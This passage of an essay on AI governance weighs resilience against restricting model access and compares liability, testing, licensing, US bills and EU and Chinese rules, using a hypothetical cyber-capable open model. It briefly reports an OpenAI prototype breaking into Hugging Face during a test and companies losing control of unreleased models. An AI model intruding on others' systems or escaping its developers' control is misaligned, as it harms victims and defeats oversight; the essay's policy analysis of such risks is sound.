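Toner would restrict access briefly to gain time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more suspicious of restriction. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. Slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse, since a criminal can use a new model on the day it appears. For misuse, they argue that the most effective defences lie outside the model.

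In phishing, for example, an attacker gathers details about an employee from social media, has a model write a persuasive email linking to a fake website, and uses the password stolen there to get into the company's systems. Nothing in the request to the model shows whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so a developer could prevent the fraud only by refusing many honest customers as well. But email filters can catch the message, browsers can block the fake website, and trained staff can become suspicious, whichever model wrote the text.

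Someone planning a biological attack similarly has to get materials and equipment and develop practical skills that are hard to learn from written instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor propose screening orders, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI.

With many defences, protection doesn't depend on any single one. Suppose five independent defences each stop half of all attacks. About 3% of attacks get through, or about 6% if one defence fails completely. A single restriction on access that stops 95% of attackers does nearly as well while it holds, but it stops nobody once someone steals or publishes the model.

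The calculation assumes that what gets an attacker past one defence does not help with the next. A capable AI system might help with all five, which would make them much weaker together than they look. The calculation is also not a reason to reject restrictions, since a restriction could serve as a sixth defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents resilience as a further layer that complements safeguards on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor are less willing to combine the two because they think restriction weakens the other layers. They argue that it concentrates the market, so that one flaw in a popular model can affect thousands of products, and that it leaves only a few companies' researchers with the deep access that safety research needs.

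### Ordinary and extraordinary intervention

In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor set out which government interventions they object to, in a further essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it has of these features:

1. It restricts people because of harm that officials expect, when there is no clear evidence yet that the harm will occur. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive measure would deal with the danger.
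2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
3. It bypasses the normal process of making law, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

They don't rule such measures out, but want stronger reasons for them. They regard voluntary testing before release as a mild intervention that could give defenders time, and US export controls on chips as a modest one. Licensing every capable model and restricting open weights would be much stronger interventions. The restrictions that the US government placed on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026 were also much stronger. Officials imposed them by executive decision because they feared attacks, and restricted companies instead of attackers. Lawfare reported that the government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month.

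The kind of testing law Amodei wants would have only the first two features, because a legislature would have passed it. The second feature is the most disputable. Countries regulate the sale of explosives even though the seller is not the bomber, and a developer that publishes a model after learning that it can help make a pathogen has some responsibility for what follows. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case when the danger is less specific, since nearly any useful tool can help a criminal somehow.

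Narayanan and Kapoor also cite American precedents. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein first proposed making it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version, which covered people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials relaxed these rules, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But they acknowledge that Americans have accepted new state powers in other cases, such as the growth of FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

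Their case is weakest on practical grounds, as they admit. Resilience needs legislation, money, early-warning systems and cooperation between many agencies, and the US government has a poor record on all of these. They call its responses so far underwhelming. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, since the president can do it alone, and it is satisfying because the burden falls on the firms that created the danger. They expect governments that neglect resilience to impose harsher and less effective controls later.

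A fair comparison is therefore between restrictions as governments would really run them and defences as governments would really build them. A hospital with old computers and no security staff gains nothing from defences that are proposed but never built. But a government too weak to build those defences would also have to run a licensing system, judge models competently and keep its own copies of dangerous ones from leaking. One practical advantage of resilience is that parts of it don't need the national government. A city can improve its water company's security, and a browser maker can block more malicious sites.

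### Defensive acceleration

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposes making defence a goal of technology. He calls this programme "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin mainly emphasises speeding up protection, and adds that this protection should not depend on a central authority.

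Buterin explains the programme by describing what goes wrong when each part is missing. People who want fast, decentralised technology without defence leave the world open to catastrophe, or to a strongman who offers protection from it. People who want defence but accept central control overlook that the central authority may itself be the danger. He gives the example of Covid, when the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. People who want decentralised defence without growth give up enormous benefits and let anyone who secretly continues developing technology get ahead.

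Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and pocket devices detect the new virus within a day or so of its identification. About 60% of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. If each infected person would otherwise infect two others in filtered air, and that 60% infect nobody, each case leads to an average of 0.8 new cases (2 × 0.4) and the outbreak dies out. Nobody has to identify the attacker, monitor laboratories or force the other 40% to cooperate.

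Buterin answers the question of trust differently. He wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". A society has to trust somebody a great deal if attack is easy, but if defence is easy it can leave both its citizens and its officials fairly free, because neither can do irreparable damage.

But defences can replace trust only once they exist, and the objection Buterin found most compelling was that there may not be time to build them. If superintelligence is only a few years away, people must also slow down the dangerous technologies. He responds with two measures. One is legal liability, which he would place mainly on users and on companies that offer AI as a service, and perhaps also on the owners of any equipment that an AI system hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. Owner liability would give people a strong reason to secure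 their machines, but it could also ruin a small clinic that was hacked by a far more capable attacker.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer devices, would need weekly signatures from three major international bodies to keep working, and at least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would authorise all the chips, so no government could exempt its own army.

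Because all three signatures would be necessary, any one body could stop nearly all large-scale AI, which is the veto problem Bostrom and colleagues found in rules requiring unanimity. If each body had an independent 5% chance per year of withholding its signature by mistake, the annual chance of a needless shutdown would be about 14%. Someone who fears extinction might accept that risk, but the signature requirement is an unusually powerful central control for a programme meant to avoid central control. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what needs a supercomputer today.

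Somebody also has to pay for the defences. Clean air and secure open-source code protect everyone, including people who contribute nothing, so companies have little reason to supply enough of them. Buterin notes that the leading projects in most of the fields he cares about are proprietary, and he has spent years designing ways for communities to fund shared goods. A government could fund the defences through taxes, but that would raise the problem Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

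### If AI is not a normal technology

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, calls *AI as Normal Technology* one of the wisest things he has read about AI, but asks what happens if it is wrong. He agrees that the economy looked normal in spring 2026, with average growth and US unemployment below 5%. But he says AI might learn to improve itself, and cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a 60% chance of this by 2028. Thompson contrasts this with cars, which changed the world but didn't turn themselves into more powerful machines. According to the reply by Narayanan and Kapoor, he also argues that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers did not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary rules on what companies may sell.

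They answer that society has absorbed abrupt changes before. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them widely and could use them better than attackers because they had fuller access to their own systems. The early internet was more painful, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, but better software and faster repairs eventually restored the balance. They also warn that AI will not be the last powerful digital technology, and that emergency powers will become permanent if each new technology is used to justify them.

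This is a good answer to the part of Thompson's objection about surprise. Restricting particular models requires officials to know which abilities are dangerous, but many general defences don't. Filtered air protects people even from a pathogen nobody has thought of yet, and a backup power system works whatever kind of attack cut the main supply. Unpredictable capabilities are therefore a reason to build more resilience, though the defences may still be too weak.

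Defence is a much weaker answer to self-improving AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, after which estimates of what AI cannot do would no longer matter. In all of Narayanan and Kapoor's precedents, the attackers and defenders were people, and there was time to learn from the first attacks. Their 2025 essay called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They argued that an AI system would have to perform reliably in minor tasks before anyone let it make important decisions.

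The Hugging Face incident counts against that reassurance, because OpenAI's prototype broke in during a test, before any customer had adopted it. But it also supports their confidence in distributed defences, because the victim rather than the developer contained the intrusion. The two sides disagree about whether the same defences would contain a much more capable system.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that encouraging open models, making AI widely available for defence, and having several competing regulators could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend all three, but would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. That would be hardest with open models, since nobody can recall them once they are released. They see no such risk in early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers or more technical expertise in government, which would help whichever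 side is right.

### What it means to democratise AI

Resilience reduces the damage from a bad decision about access, but somebody still has to decide. Companies that publish their models often say they are democratising AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish four meanings of the term in *Democratising AI*. The last column of the table applies their distinction to open weights.

| What people democratise | What more people get | Whether publishing a model's weights achieves it |
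|---|---|---|
| Use | The ability to use AI | Partly; a cheap closed service may reach more people |
| Development | The ability to build and adapt AI | Largely, for people who also have computing power and skill |
| Profits | A share of the money AI earns | Only indirectly, through competition; taxes do it more directly |
| Governance | Influence over decisions about AI | No; the developer has already made the decision |

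The four can conflict. If most citizens want a model restricted, a government that follows their wishes democratises governance but limits use. Seger and colleagues give governance priority because they think the other three are valuable only when the people affected want them. Democracies already restrict some medicines and regulate laboratories that hold dangerous materials, and few people call that undemocratic.

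Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended publishing the image generator Stable Diffusion by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". But Stability AI was also unelected, and it made an irreversible decision for everybody when it published the model's weights. Publication gave other people power over how the model was used, though they had no say in whether to publish it.

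People can also benefit from a model without having access to it. Few people outside pharmaceutical research need an AI system that designs drugs, and someone could use the same system to design poisons. Seger and colleagues suggest that a designated user could run it under controlled conditions and make the resulting medicines available to everyone. This would satisfy a patient but would not address Howard's main concern, which was that those who run such systems gain power over everyone else.

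### How a public could decide

Citizens can influence decisions about AI through the legislatures they elect, which is the obvious route for most rules. But legislatures can be slow and deadlocked, and their authority ends at the border. A company can also invite public comments, though Seger and colleagues point out that this attracts a self-selected group with only a weak claim to speak for the public. They prefer representative deliberation, in which organisers select participants by lot so that the group resembles the population. The participants hear from experts and interested parties, discuss the question and make recommendations. The aim is legitimacy, meaning people accept the process as fair even when they dislike the outcome.

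A citizens' assembly is the best-known form of this. In Ireland, 99 randomly selected citizens considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion over several weekends in 2016 and 2017 and recommended ending it. Parliament then put the question to a referendum, and in 2018 about 66% of voters chose to end the ban. The assembly could not change the law, but it mattered because politicians had a way to turn its advice into a binding decision.

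Public involvement in AI has mostly concerned how models behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) believe the resulting model, described in *Collective Constitutional AI*, was the first language model trained on principles that the public had chosen together. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and contributed 1,127 statements. The organisers then removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, leaving 275.

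An algorithm sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the organisers chose statements with strong support in both. For each statement, they estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. A statement needed a score of 0.723 for inclusion, so if both groups were equally favourable, just over 85% of each had to agree. If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agreed, the statement would score about 0.48 and be left out. This would happen even if the first group was twice as large as the second, in which case 80% of all participants would have agreed.

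About half the ideas in Anthropic's existing rules for its Claude models also appeared in the public's rules, which put more emphasis on impartiality and on serving people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each set of rules and kept everything else the same. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests (72.3% and 72.4% on one of them), and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Nobody directly measured how closely either model followed its rules.

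*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. The scoring method reduces this problem for a minority large and distinct enough to form its own group, but it doesn't help a small minority whose members the algorithm spreads across both groups. If 5% of each group strongly oppose a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores about 0.90 and easily passes.

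A more serious limitation for decisions about access is that the method selects statements on which people already agree. Hardly anyone opposes a respectful, truthful chatbot, but publishing a model that would help thousands of clinics and perhaps a few terrorists involves a trade-off. Huang and colleagues left their own model to resolve conflicts between principles. The exercise showed that a thousand strangers can write workable rules, but it did not test whether they could settle a question on which every answer has serious drawbacks.

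*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) calls this exercise and Meta's Community Forums first steps, and proposes a scale of "democracy levels" for judging how far an organisation has moved towards democratic decision-making. The scale is useful because companies can easily consult the public without giving up any power. A company that asks an assembly for advice on its chatbot's behaviour gives up far less power than one that promises to follow an assembly's decision on a release.

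### Whether citizens know enough, and who asks the questions

Critics can reasonably doubt that ordinary people know enough to decide about frontier models. Huang and colleagues encountered this problem when their pilot produced poor data, so they excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends. This made the answers more useful but the sample less representative. The screening was also a very mild version of the test that Brennan would give to voters.

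The objection is stronger for some questions than for others. Citizens have no special insight into whether a model can guide someone through making a virus, so a vote would be a bad way to find out. But a test result doesn't determine how people should respond to it. Seger made this point on the Carnegie Council podcast about early rules that required developers to evaluate large models but didn't settle what they should do if they found something dangerous. How much risk to accept for cheaper medicine or more competition depends on what people value, and biologists have no special authority over that. Dewey divided the work between experts and the public in much the same way.

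An assembly's main advantage over an opinion poll is that its members can learn about the issue. Someone who tells a pollster that AI needs more testing doesn't have to consider who would pay for the tests or which useful products they would delay. Assembly members can hear the arguments for and against more testing. But they all hear the same experts and, as with Condorcet's voters, adding members would not correct errors in a shared briefing.

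Organisers also influence the result before anyone votes. In the 2023 exercise they wrote 21 opening statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing rules. They deleted or reworded others, and excluded a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity because changing the model's rules could not make that possible. Huang and colleagues think the opening statements made little difference among 275, and they published the anonymised data so others could check. The choice of topic mattered more. The organisers asked how a chatbot should behave, and participants who thought the company should publish its weights, or should not build the next model at all, had no way to put either view into effect.

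Every process has this weakness to some degree, including legislatures and company boards. An assembly on access would be more credible if a body independent of both AI companies and their opponents ran it, if experts who disagree with each other briefed the members, and if members could add questions. It would probably have to set general rules, such as how dangerous a model must be for its weights to stay private, because developers release models faster than an assembly can meet.

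Even a perfectly fair assembly would represent only its own public. If Americans voted to keep a capability private, a Chinese company could still publish it, and if they voted for release, people in other countries would face the consequences without having had a vote. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have already concluded that nobody can confine AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users. A public that prefers restriction may therefore only delay wider access, and would still have to decide how much to spend on defences in the meantime.

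## How each view becomes a rule about access

Two people who trust the same institutions can still want different laws, because their preferences also depend on how serious they think the danger is and when they want officials to act.

People who trust the public to correct errors, and who fear anyone with the power to forbid a release, want the law to let anyone publish a model and to punish people only after misuse occurs. This approach assumes that people can repair most harm or protect the likely targets. The same beliefs lead to Howard's rules on use, and to widening access through public funding for computing power and legal protection for developers who publish their models' weights.

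People who think a few attackers could do irreparable harm want somebody to decide whether a model is safe before its weights are released, since nobody can recall them afterwards. Their choice of who decides depends on whom they distrust. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking senators to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. Their reasons were largely distrust of the companies, which they said had repeatedly released products that endangered users and had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. People who also distrust officials might prefer independent evaluators. Those who mainly fear loss of control need rules on training and internal use, because it could happen before a model is released.

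People who prioritise resilience need information and time, so they favour disclosure, incident reports and sometimes a short delay. People who prioritise public decision-making could accept any of these rules, as long as citizens or their representatives choose how much risk to allow.

The table compares nine kinds of rule. Most real laws combine several of them.

| Rule | What it covers | Who decides | When | Whose judgement it relies on |
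|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | What people do with a model | Legislators, then courts and regulators of each industry | When someone uses the model | Developers' on release, users' within the law |
| Liability | Harm that a developer or user causes | Courts | After the harm | Developers', since they must predict the harm and the verdict |
| Disclosure | What developers publish or report | The developer | Before and after release | The developer's, open to outside criticism |
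| Mandatory testing | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Evaluators, and whoever sets the pass mark | Before release | Technical experts' |
| Licensing | Release, and sometimes training | A public authority | Before release or training | The state's |
| Regulation of companies | How large developers run their research and security | A regulator, often with auditors | Continuously | Regulators' and auditors' |
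| Safe harbour for open weights | The legal risks of a developer that publishes weights | The developer, if it meets the conditions | Conditions before release, protection afterwards | Developers' and the public's |
| Public computing resources | Who can afford to study and build models | Whoever allocates the computing time | During research | Researchers' and funders' |
| International limits | Training, chips or exports in several countries | Governments jointly | Before training or export | States' and inspectors' |

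### One model under nine rules

Suppose an American developer wants to publish the weights of a model that can exploit 85% of the software flaws in Moonshot's test, compared with 81% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both criminals and security firms would want the model. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, counts authorised security testing among the legitimate professional uses of open models.

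Rules on use would let the developer publish immediately. Breaking into a computer is already a crime, whatever tool the attacker uses. But rules on use aren't always less burdensome than rules on developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules on use can discourage people from adopting AI by raising their compliance costs. A small security firm might have to complete paperwork that an anonymous attacker would ignore.

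Liability would also let the developer publish, but might make it hesitate. Suppose it expects to earn $50 million from publishing and sees a 5% chance of an attack that costs $10 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, ten times the gain. But if the company is worth $300 million, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $15 million and publishing still looks profitable. Compulsory insurance for the full $10 billion would correct this, but insurers could then stop a release by refusing to cover it, much as a licensing authority could.

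A disclosure rule would make the developer report the 85% result and explain its decision. That would warn defenders, but it would also tell criminals which model to download. Khan (2026) warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that a company writing its own report could omit nearly anything by calling it a trade secret or a security matter. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its own policy would not correct these omissions. Khan suggests filing a complete version confidentially with a regulator.

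With mandatory testing, the result depends on the standard. A limit of 50% would stop this model. A standard based on what the model adds to existing tools might not, because attackers can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro. That standard is reasonable for judging one release, but applying it repeatedly could permit almost any model. If each new open model could score up to five points more than the last, ten passing releases would be enough to get from Kimi K3's 33% to K3.1 Pro's 81%.

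A licensing authority could consider more than the score, such as whether water companies have had time to repair their systems. It might allow trusted access for six months and then publication. But its officials would have a reason to be too cautious. They would face an inquiry if they approved a model and someone used it against a hospital, while few people would notice the attacks that security firms could have prevented with a model the officials had refused.

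If the law regulates companies, the developer's size matters. A large developer would have to show that it makes release decisions carefully, and a regulator might be able to overrule it. A startup below the size threshold could publish an identical file without asking permission.

A safe harbour could protect the developer from lawsuits if it had tested the model and documented the results. Without the $15 million expected loss, it would be more likely to publish. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a different bargain. Leading labs want antitrust protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The cyber model might fail that evaluation, but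 the developer would still have to publish a safer one.

Public computing resources would let universities and defenders study such a model on shared machines. This would remove one reason for publishing it but would not determine whether the developer could publish. An international agreement could stop the release in every participating country, but a developer elsewhere could still publish a comparable model.

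### Choosing what triggers a rule

Many proposals cover a model once its training has used a certain amount of computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (Ball now works at OpenAI) think training computation is a poor guide to danger. Their main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A later version added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The governor vetoed it that September. The same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but was better at mathematics and coding than many frontier models.

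Models like o1-mini get better answers by doing more computation after a user asks a question, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation. Even training computation is hard to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed runs, or the computation that another model used to write the training data. If a large model produces a better design and a small model then uses it, a regulator would have to decide whether the small model counts as well. Each state could answer these questions differently.

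Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much the threshold matters. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A model with 104 billion active parameters would therefore reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens, but would need about 160 trillion to reach the 10^26 threshold in an American bill. A model of this size could face the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models without counting as a frontier model under the American bill. Computation spent on reinforcement learning would raise the total.

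Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power. The regulator could examine everything such a company does, including how it protects research secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. This approach works well for the danger that a model escapes during testing. It works less well for open weights, because the company's duties do little about the copies other people hold, and a small firm could fine-tune one of those copies into something more dangerous.

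Other companies may still be able to see how people use an open model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 placed duties on companies that supply computing power, but two later state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, cover only developers. Most people will run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro through a hosting company, so duties on hosts could help catch some misuse that the developer can't see, though not misuse by attackers who run the model on their own hardware.

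### Three bills in Congress

Congress has not passed any of the three main federal bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to override such laws, so this part of the debate changed quickly. The bills will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

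**The FRONTIER Act** relies mainly on disclosure and outside assessment. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues describe the revision as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

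The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), does not ban open weights, but its definition of "deploy" includes letting others copy or modify a model, so publishing weights counts as deployment. The act also lists releasing weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment. A company that first sold the cyber model as a service might have to assess it again before publishing it.

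The heaviest duties would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed independent verifier to check whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough. A model would meet the standard if its expected benefits outweighed that risk, a much weaker requirement than the guarantee of safety that Howard feared. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Someone using the cyber model against a hospital network could plausibly cause that much harm.

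But for weapons, including cyber weapons, the definition covers only assistance "that is not publicly available". The developer could argue that Kimi K3.1 Pro already makes similar help public. A regulator might reject this argument, because another clause excludes information available elsewhere, but not if the only other source is an AI model. If the argument succeeded, each open release would make the next one easier to justify, as in the example of the five-point steps. The text also lets the regulator raise the computation threshold but not lower it, even if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation.

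*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version, explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, first for 45 days and then for 90. A suspension could work at any time for a closed model, but for an open-weight model it would have to come before the weights were uploaded. The commentary adds that only the independent verifiers would have to refer an emergency to the Secretary, and only about five companies would have to hire a verifier. A smaller developer could therefore publish its model's weights before officials understood what the model could do.

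**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, is a licensing law. Hashim and colleagues report that a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and that independent organisations would do the testing. If the cyber model counted as advanced, its developer would need approval to publish it, whereas under FRONTIER the developer could publish it unless the Secretary intervened.

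They add that MONITOR would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official. Under that practice, OpenAI began releasing a model in June 2026 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to a company announcement quoted by the Center for American Progress. Altman called this "bad news", and OpenAI launched the model broadly only after officials approved it in July. A licensing law would at least give developers a stated procedure and something to challenge in court.

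**The SAFE AI Act** goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs says that "no industry gets to police itself", while Maloy stresses clear rules and an "outside set of eyes".

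The draft also addresses loss of control. It would let CAISI, the government's centre for evaluating AI, require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. This liability rule would apply more clearly to OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face than to a criminal using published weights for an attack, because the criminal intends the attack.

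Under SAFE, evaluators would probably know about the cyber model's abilities before the developer proposed to publish it. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Several generations of open models could appear in that time.

Two other bills could restrict open weights more than the current three. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier proposal that would forbid the release of a covered model, expressly including open-source release, unless its developer complied with a federal evaluation programme. The stated aim of the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, does not expressly restrict open-source release. The Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to remain able to slow, suspend or shut them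 down, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill to require kill switch* (2026). Developers cannot do that to a copy on someone else's computer, so unless the law exempted such copies, it could amount to a ban on open weights for the systems it covers.

### Plans from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI published a non-binding blueprint for federal legislation on 2 June 2026. Khan reviewed each provision and found that the central requirement, a government evaluation before a model's release, could not block the release. The company could also go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. The developer in the example would have to submit the cyber model but could publish it even after a bad result. Its main reason not to publish would be liability, which the blueprint keeps for severe harm but does not define.

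The blueprint would also replace state laws on frontier safety, and Khan is concerned about the timing. California's SB 53 is already in force, but there are no agreed ways yet to measure loss of control or self-improvement. If Congress overrode the states before those measures existed, there could be years in which neither set of rules worked. The blueprint does ask for risk assessments that fit how a company releases its model. Applied strictly, this would require testing an open model as an attacker would have it, without the filters of a hosted service.

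Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would give the government more power. Khan compares the two and notes that Anthropic's would let officials block or reverse a release that failed its tests, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. Reversal works for Fable but not for open weights, so a regulator with both powers would have to be stricter with open models before release, even if nobody involved dislikes openness.

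In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The cyber model might be dangerous without meeting that test, because nobody could say when an attack would come. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording because it was not precise enough.

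Amodei proposed stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026): mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside frontier labs and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. These are also proposals for legislation, so they bind nobody yet. Because they apply mainly to training and internal use, a frontier lab would have to satisfy the evaluators long before it had any weights to publish. A small company fine-tuning somebody else's open model might never have to deal with evaluators.

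### Rules in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act, which is already binding law, exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from providing technical documentation to regulators and to companies that build on the model. To qualify, developers must publish the weights and let anyone use, modify and share the model, including commercially. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

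The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. If the cyber model crossed that threshold and its developer offered it in the EU, the developer would have to notify the European Commission, test the model against simulated attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer would not need a licence to publish it. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to the Act's preamble, compliance may be harder after an open release, so early notification is especially important for models that developers plan to publish.

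China's draft export controls, announced on 16 October 2026, list 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface. Technology that is already public is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until the list takes effect, exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

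A Chinese developer with the same cyber model might therefore need the state's permission to publish it, though the procedure would be easier than for other restricted exports. The government says one aim is to prevent misuse. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face a few weeks after the draft appeared, so any final rules will not affect that model.

### Commercial interests and beliefs

The companies that signed the July letter on open weights said they wanted innovation, security and American leadership. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubted that this was the whole explanation. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models. Replit, which builds its service on other companies' models, gains from cheaper ones, and its president said that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. OpenAI had just seen the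 government delay one of its releases and had reason to fear more intervention.

Such interests explain why a company speaks up, but they predict its position less well. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all depend on selling closed models, yet two signed the letter and one did not. OpenAI had been more guarded two days before the letter appeared, when Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the company supported open source within a "national framework" that it had not described.

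OpenAI's view of licensing has changed as well. In May 2023 Altman asked Congress for an agency that would license powerful models, but under the company's 2026 blueprint, evaluators can't block a release. A cynical explanation is that licensing looked useful to OpenAI when it might keep out smaller competitors, and less useful once officials began delaying its own models. Another explanation that fits the same events is that the company learned from the delays that officials handle such powers badly.

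David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, suspects regulatory capture. Axios reported that he and other critics argue that safety rules could protect the largest companies by making it harder for others to release models. Anthropic could easily afford a test that costs $10 million to pass, but a startup might not be able to. This difference is a good reason to exempt small developers or pay for their tests, though exemptions would let some dangerous open models through. It is weaker evidence about the motives of those who propose the rules, since someone who sincerely feared these models would propose many of the same ones.

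A position says more about its holder's beliefs when it goes against the holder's interests. Chinese open-weight models compete with Anthropic on price, so a ban on American companies using them would probably have brought it customers. Amodei opposed the ban and, as quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*, said that the higher risk of open weights doesn't depend on whether they come from China. But he also supports limits on distillation and chip exports, which would slow the same competitors. Anthropic's belief conflicts with its interest on the ban, but not on the rest of its programme.

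The leaked October bill is evidence in the other direction. Anthropic has long said that it would support strict rules even against its own interests. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous release than existing law does. He concludes that business interests had prevailed. By October, FRONTIER was already before the House with sponsors from both parties, which makes it less likely that the company circulated a weak bill because it thought Congress wouldn't pass a strong one.

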